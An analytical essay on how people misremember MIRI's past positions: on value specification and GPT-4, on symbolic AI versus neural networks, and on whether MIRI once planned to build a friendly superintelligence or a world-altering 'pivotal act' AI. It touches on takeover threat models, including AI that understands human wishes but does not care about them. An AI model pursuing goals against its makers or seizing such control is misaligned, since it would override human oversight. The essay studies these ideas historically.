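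The students' memories shifted towards what they believed had happened, whether or not it had. Nobody has yet seen how a superintelligence behaves, and people disagree about whether today's AI shows alignment to be easy or hard, so two people who took part in the same discussion in 2015 may misremember it in different directions. They may also have a motive to misremember it. Critics of MIRI can discount its present warnings if it expected the wrong kind of machine, while its defenders have no mistakes to explain if it never committed itself. Dated texts are the best check on both hindsight and motive.

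### Did they think machines would misunderstand us?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, usually did what people meant, not just what they typed. Critics asked why MIRI's best-known writers (Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger) had not become more optimistic. They often pointed to Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", in which someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the wish-granting device throws her out of the building. A machine with GPT-4's common sense would have understood that the person wanted her rescued. MIRI's defenders replied that a superintelligence would of course understand what people wanted, and that the problem had always been getting it to care.

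Matthew Barnett, who researches trends in AI, thinks neither side had the history quite right. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he agrees that MIRI never expected machines to be unable to understand human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them. His argument is about something between understanding values and caring about them, which MIRI called value identification. This means giving a computer an explicit function that people can use to judge how good any outcome is. A machine could understand our values without giving us such a function, since it might lie or say nothing, and it could give us one without acting on it. Barnett thinks GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

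Barnett then quotes passages where MIRI treated this as hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener and Minsky had before him, and blamed the flood on instructions that left out most of what the apprentice cared about. He called the story "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He thought the critical work was both to design a process by which a machine could learn the right objective and to make sure the machine pursued it.

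Barnett also rereads Bensinger's "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", the essay behind the defenders' slogan. Bensinger's genie follows its instructions exactly and disregards only what the programmers meant by them, so the essay is partly about how hard it is to write down the right goal. But people cite it as if it were about a machine that disregards its instructions.

Yudkowsky has answered this kind of criticism by saying that if anyone had asked, MIRI would certainly have said that a superintelligence would be very good at predicting what people write. He wished someone had archived the old conversations so he could show how often they separated prediction from preference. His recollection of what he would have said is weak evidence on its own. Bensinger offered better evidence when he cited MIRI's first technical research agenda, from 2014, and called it a "weirdly common misunderstanding"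 that MIRI's case relied on machines being bad at language. He added that if people at MIRI had believed this, it should be easy to find one of them saying so in twenty years of work. This is an argument from silence, but a good one, because they wrote constantly and publicly about why alignment was hard.

A 2017 version of the agenda, which Barnett quotes, supports each side on a different point. According to the agenda, a system smart enough to work out its makers' goals must also "somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". People, for example, know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraception anyway. This matches what Bensinger says MIRI believed. But the next paragraph describes writing out an operator's full intentions for a machine as "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". MIRI proposed that machines instead learn what people value from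 training data, much as they learn to recognise cats in pictures. It thought learning might succeed where programming would fail, but treated this as an unsolved research problem. Language models later learned much about what people value as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Barnett guesses that the problem looked so hard to MIRI's writers because they expected machines to master language only just before becoming dangerous. In 2010 someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." On that view, a machine able to explain our values to us would arrive too late to help us design a safe one. Yudkowsky called the remark a tagline, which is not a forecast, but Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could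 match people at science in general. Their mistake was a default expectation about timing.

Barnett's argument has a gap too. He describes value identification as specifying a function that a machine can safely optimise, but his evidence is that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to the questions people ask it. A machine searching for whatever scores highest may find some strange case in which the function is badly wrong, a problem known in early LessWrong discussions as edge instantiation. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, since the essay about wishes is about the judgments "you would make", which are already in an ordinary person's head. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't settle whether a function as good as an ordinary person's judgment would stay reliable under such a search.

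MIRI's defenders are therefore right that its case never depended on machines failing to understand us, and Barnett is right that MIRI also thought getting a usable statement of our values would be hard. The texts he quotes don't show how much of the whole problem MIRI thought this was. Soares has since written that he has "long said" that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. An early text in which he said so would be better evidence than his recollection.

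### Other researchers' memories

Barnett has made a similar complaint about the wider field. He became heavily involved in alignment discussions in 2019, and remembers that people considered it a real problem to get a robot to clean a room without breaking the vases. Once such a robot exists, he expects many of them to say they never thought this was the hard part. His example is a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov that presents the problem and tries to solve it.

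Shah conceded that when he joined the field in late 2017, he thought of the problem as constructing a utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is) for an AI to maximise, a view he now calls "clearly wrong". But he warned against relying on papers written for machine-learning conferences, because their authors could not always give their real reasons. He had heard of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by AGI safety. Some people also doubted the vase research at the time. Abram Demski had warned that methods which protect vases from existing systems might fail badly with very intelligent ones, and that a large literature on such methods could make the safety problem worse.

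Paul Christiano, who worked on training language models from human feedback, told Barnett he had expected AI to be able to predict what people would approve of long before it became catastrophically dangerous. He cited his writing from 2014 to 2020, invited readers to find passages that showed otherwise, and said his own reading of it was probably "very biased". He shared some of Barnett's frustration with Yudkowsky, who he thought had not acknowledged how different 2023 looked from the future Yudkowsky's writing suggested.

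Christiano also admitted that he had mistakenly expected reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks to matter more by 2023 than it did. He then looked up some of his forecasts from autumn 2018 and judged them pretty reasonable. He had given a 7.5% chance that training on short tasks would produce AI able to transform the world by 2028, and another 7.5% that by then it could produce models smart enough to do so, with only engineering problems in the way. About a year later, a reader asked whether the release of "reasoning" models meant he had been less wrong about reinforcement learning than he thought. The same forecast looked better or worse depending on the state of AI when someone reread it.

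### Did MIRI expect symbolic AI?

MIRI's expectations about AI design came up again in December 2025, when it posted *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum to try to raise $6 million. A commenter called Yarrow quoted Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book from that year. Collier wrote that the AI models Yudkowsky described around 2008 were hand-coded and that today's are trained neural networks, but that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". Yarrow added that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky thought symbolic AI was more likely to lead to AGI than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, and that he then changed his mind without ever explaining why.

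Another reader called this "made up" and quoted "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a 2008 blog post in which Yudkowsky wrote that the systems usually called good old-fashioned AI would never become generally intelligent, even on "a computer the size of the moon". Yarrow insisted that Yudkowsky had made the remark in a Facebook group, and suggested that Yudkowsky might have meant another kind of symbolic AI. The reader asked to see the remark.

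After checking the old comments, Yarrow added a notice on 18 January 2026 to the comments in this thread and others, admitting to having "misremembered some important details" of exchanges with Yudkowsky and Bensinger between about 2016 and 2018. The notice asks readers to treat the recollection as "unreliable memory" and links to an account of the old comments. Yarrow deserves credit for making a correction that weakened Yarrow's own argument.

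The memory seems to have become firmer over time. A question posted on LessWrong in 2023 describes the same Facebook discussion in some of the same phrases, so its author was probably Yarrow. It places the discussion between 2014 and 2017, and its author admits to remembering the part about symbolic AI "less clearly", a doubt that had disappeared by 2025. Hindsight bias in the usual sense makes old predictions look more accurate, so it doesn't explain a mistaken memory that made Yudkowsky's look worse. Yarrow may have mixed up two people's remarks, since the notice also names Bensinger, but it doesn't say which details were wrong.

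Yudkowsky's published writing about neural networks before they became successful was mostly unfavourable. In his 2007 parable about people trying to build a calculator without understanding arithmetic, one foolish proposal is to train a neural network to do sums without knowing how it does them. In the 2008 blog post, he wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years, by which he meant that they had not yet succeeded. He said that this alone supported no particular conclusion, and he objected mainly to people who still presented the idea as revolutionary. But in the comments he described himself as "no fan of neurons".

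Yudkowsky gave his main reason in a book chapter published the same year, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He wrote that users have no idea how neural networks reach decisions, and that the people who developed the networks had not been thinking about long-term safety. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself repeatedly while keeping exactly the same goal. In his "nightmare scenario", people could combine powerful, mature and public techniques into an unfriendly AI, but would have to redo thirty years of work to build a friendly one.

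Yudkowsky rejected both traditional symbolic AI and deep learning, the two options that people now argue about. Many other methods exist, including evolutionary programming and programs that reason with probabilities. He hoped for a design that its makers could understand mathematically. This was a view about what would be safe, and he could hold it while fearing that something opaque would come first. One forum contributor had the impression that he also thought logical and probabilistic methods were more likely to produce AGI soon, but acknowledged that this might be wrong.

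Yudkowsky underestimated neural networks. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who followed the subject at the time, wrote that both he and Yudkowsky, along with nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked into them, got the timing wrong. In 2021 Yudkowsky was still not convinced that simply making GPT models much larger would produce human-level performance. In a 2023 interview, he said that GPT-4 had gone "past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us" and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. That year he also told a TED audience that AI smarter than humanity might be "zero to two more breakthroughs" away.

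Collier credits Yudkowsky with admitting the mistake. Yarrow complained that Yudkowsky had not explained it, and these remarks don't show when he changed his mind or what persuaded him. One suggestion is that he was persuaded by the 2016 victory of AlphaGo, a program that used neural networks to beat a champion at Go. The evidence for this is someone's memory of hearing a MIRI employee say that Yudkowsky had been surprised.

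Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied to Yarrow that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux". Sabien said he was giving his own understanding, not Yudkowsky's words. In his account, Yudkowsky held his guesses about design loosely, and his real claim was that any system powerful enough to end all wars or take us to the stars would be extremely hard to make safe. Sabien compared this to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where it is hard to predict the program's moves but easy to predict that it will win.

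The comparison assumes that the machine is playing against us, which is the point in dispute. Collier argues that design affects whether it will, because today's systems learn from human writing and may absorb human values from it. Sabien calls this badly wrong and says that the book's online supplement answers it. Even if he is right, that answer has to be about how people build and train AI, so design must be relevant to how dangerous the result will be.

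Sabien is still right that MIRI's warning did not depend on symbolic AI. The 2008 chapter shows that Yudkowsky thought neural networks made the danger worse. But his plan for making AI safe did depend on how the AI was designed. By his own account in 1998 and 2001, he had changed his mind about methods before, and by 2008 he thought the most powerful existing techniques were incompatible with a friendly AI. If AI came from those techniques, much research on cleaner designs would be hard to apply. The published record does not show how likely he thought this was in 2015, and Yarrow's memory, since withdrawn, can't be used as evidence.

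### Did MIRI plan to build a superintelligence itself?

*MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* describes the institute's main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research to make it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It doesn't mention who was going to build it. In the early years, the institute intended to build it itself, and Yudkowsky kept to his earlier plan of building a superintelligence. In a video that went online in 2011, he says that he is supposed to "first figure out how to build a friendly AI" and then "go and actually build one". He says the institute began from the theory that someone had to do this, and that "'someone' is us".

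People who knew MIRI remember its plan differently. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued against the plan more than twelve years earlier, recently described it as a plan to build a friendly AI "to take over the world" and so reduce the risk of extinction. Another contributor, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, did not recognise this description and remembered a plan to make technical progress on alignment, create a public field of research, and improve the judgment of important decision-makers. The contributor reasoned that this plan "must be pretty old" because it also seemed to be the one in Yudkowsky's early essays.

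After rereading some of the old discussions, the contributor accepted that there had been a real debate and that a number of people had simply wanted to build the AI. Both memories may be accurate for the years they come from. The mistake was to assume that the later plan had also been the plan in earlier years. This resembles the default-expectation error, but it happened within one small circle over little more than ten years.

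The contributor found some support for a milder view of the early plan. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not strongly confident that friendly AI would be easier or safer than enhancing humans, and that he might "switch jobs" if he found a better way. Around 2011, Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, argued that one of the main reasons for a small team was that it could abandon a line of research it could not show to be safe. The contributor thinks MIRI later did this.

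The evidence is much thinner for the years after 2013. Dai claimed that if the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have been paying for an attempt to build a self-improving friendly AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked for a source. Dai cited the plan as it stood in about 2013 and said he could not remember or find a clear retraction. He also cited Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had told him that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. The lack of a retraction proves little, since organisations often drop plans without announcing it. Taylor was in a position to know, but this is Dai's memory of what Taylor said.

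Taylor's own account is more cautious. She remembers discussions at MIRI of "pivotal acts", actions large enough to remove the danger from other people's AI, such as melting all the world's GPUs (the chips that run AI). When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, she was told the act had to be much bigger. She believes MIRI was at least advising others to consider such acts, but says it is unclear to what extent MIRI expected to carry one out itself.

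The articles on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained many of these ideas, leave the same question open. They describe a limited "task" AI that carries out particular jobs for its operators, unlike a "sovereign" AI, which would act on its own for humanity's benefit. One possible job was to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising anywhere. Another was to upload human minds and run them at closer to a machine's speed. The article on task AI warns that so much power might tempt its users. Anyone who could stop the whole world from building superintelligence would have a great deal of control over the world, so Dai's phrase is not absurd. But the passages people quoted in the argument don't say that MIRI meant to have that control.

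Dai is right that the institute set out to build a friendly superintelligence, and the fundraiser's description oversimplifies its early years. Nobody in these exchanges produced a document showing when the institute gave up the idea. MIRI kept its research confidential by default for four or five years, and Sabien mentions an ambitious project in 2020 and 2021 that came to "(essentially) nothing", without saying what it was meant to produce. Internal plans or recruiting letters from that period would be better evidence than anyone's memory, but they might not reveal a single plan. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky was keener than his colleagues on building something himself, and Sabien calls MIRI "nearly a ship of Theseus", so two honest insiders could describe the same year differently.
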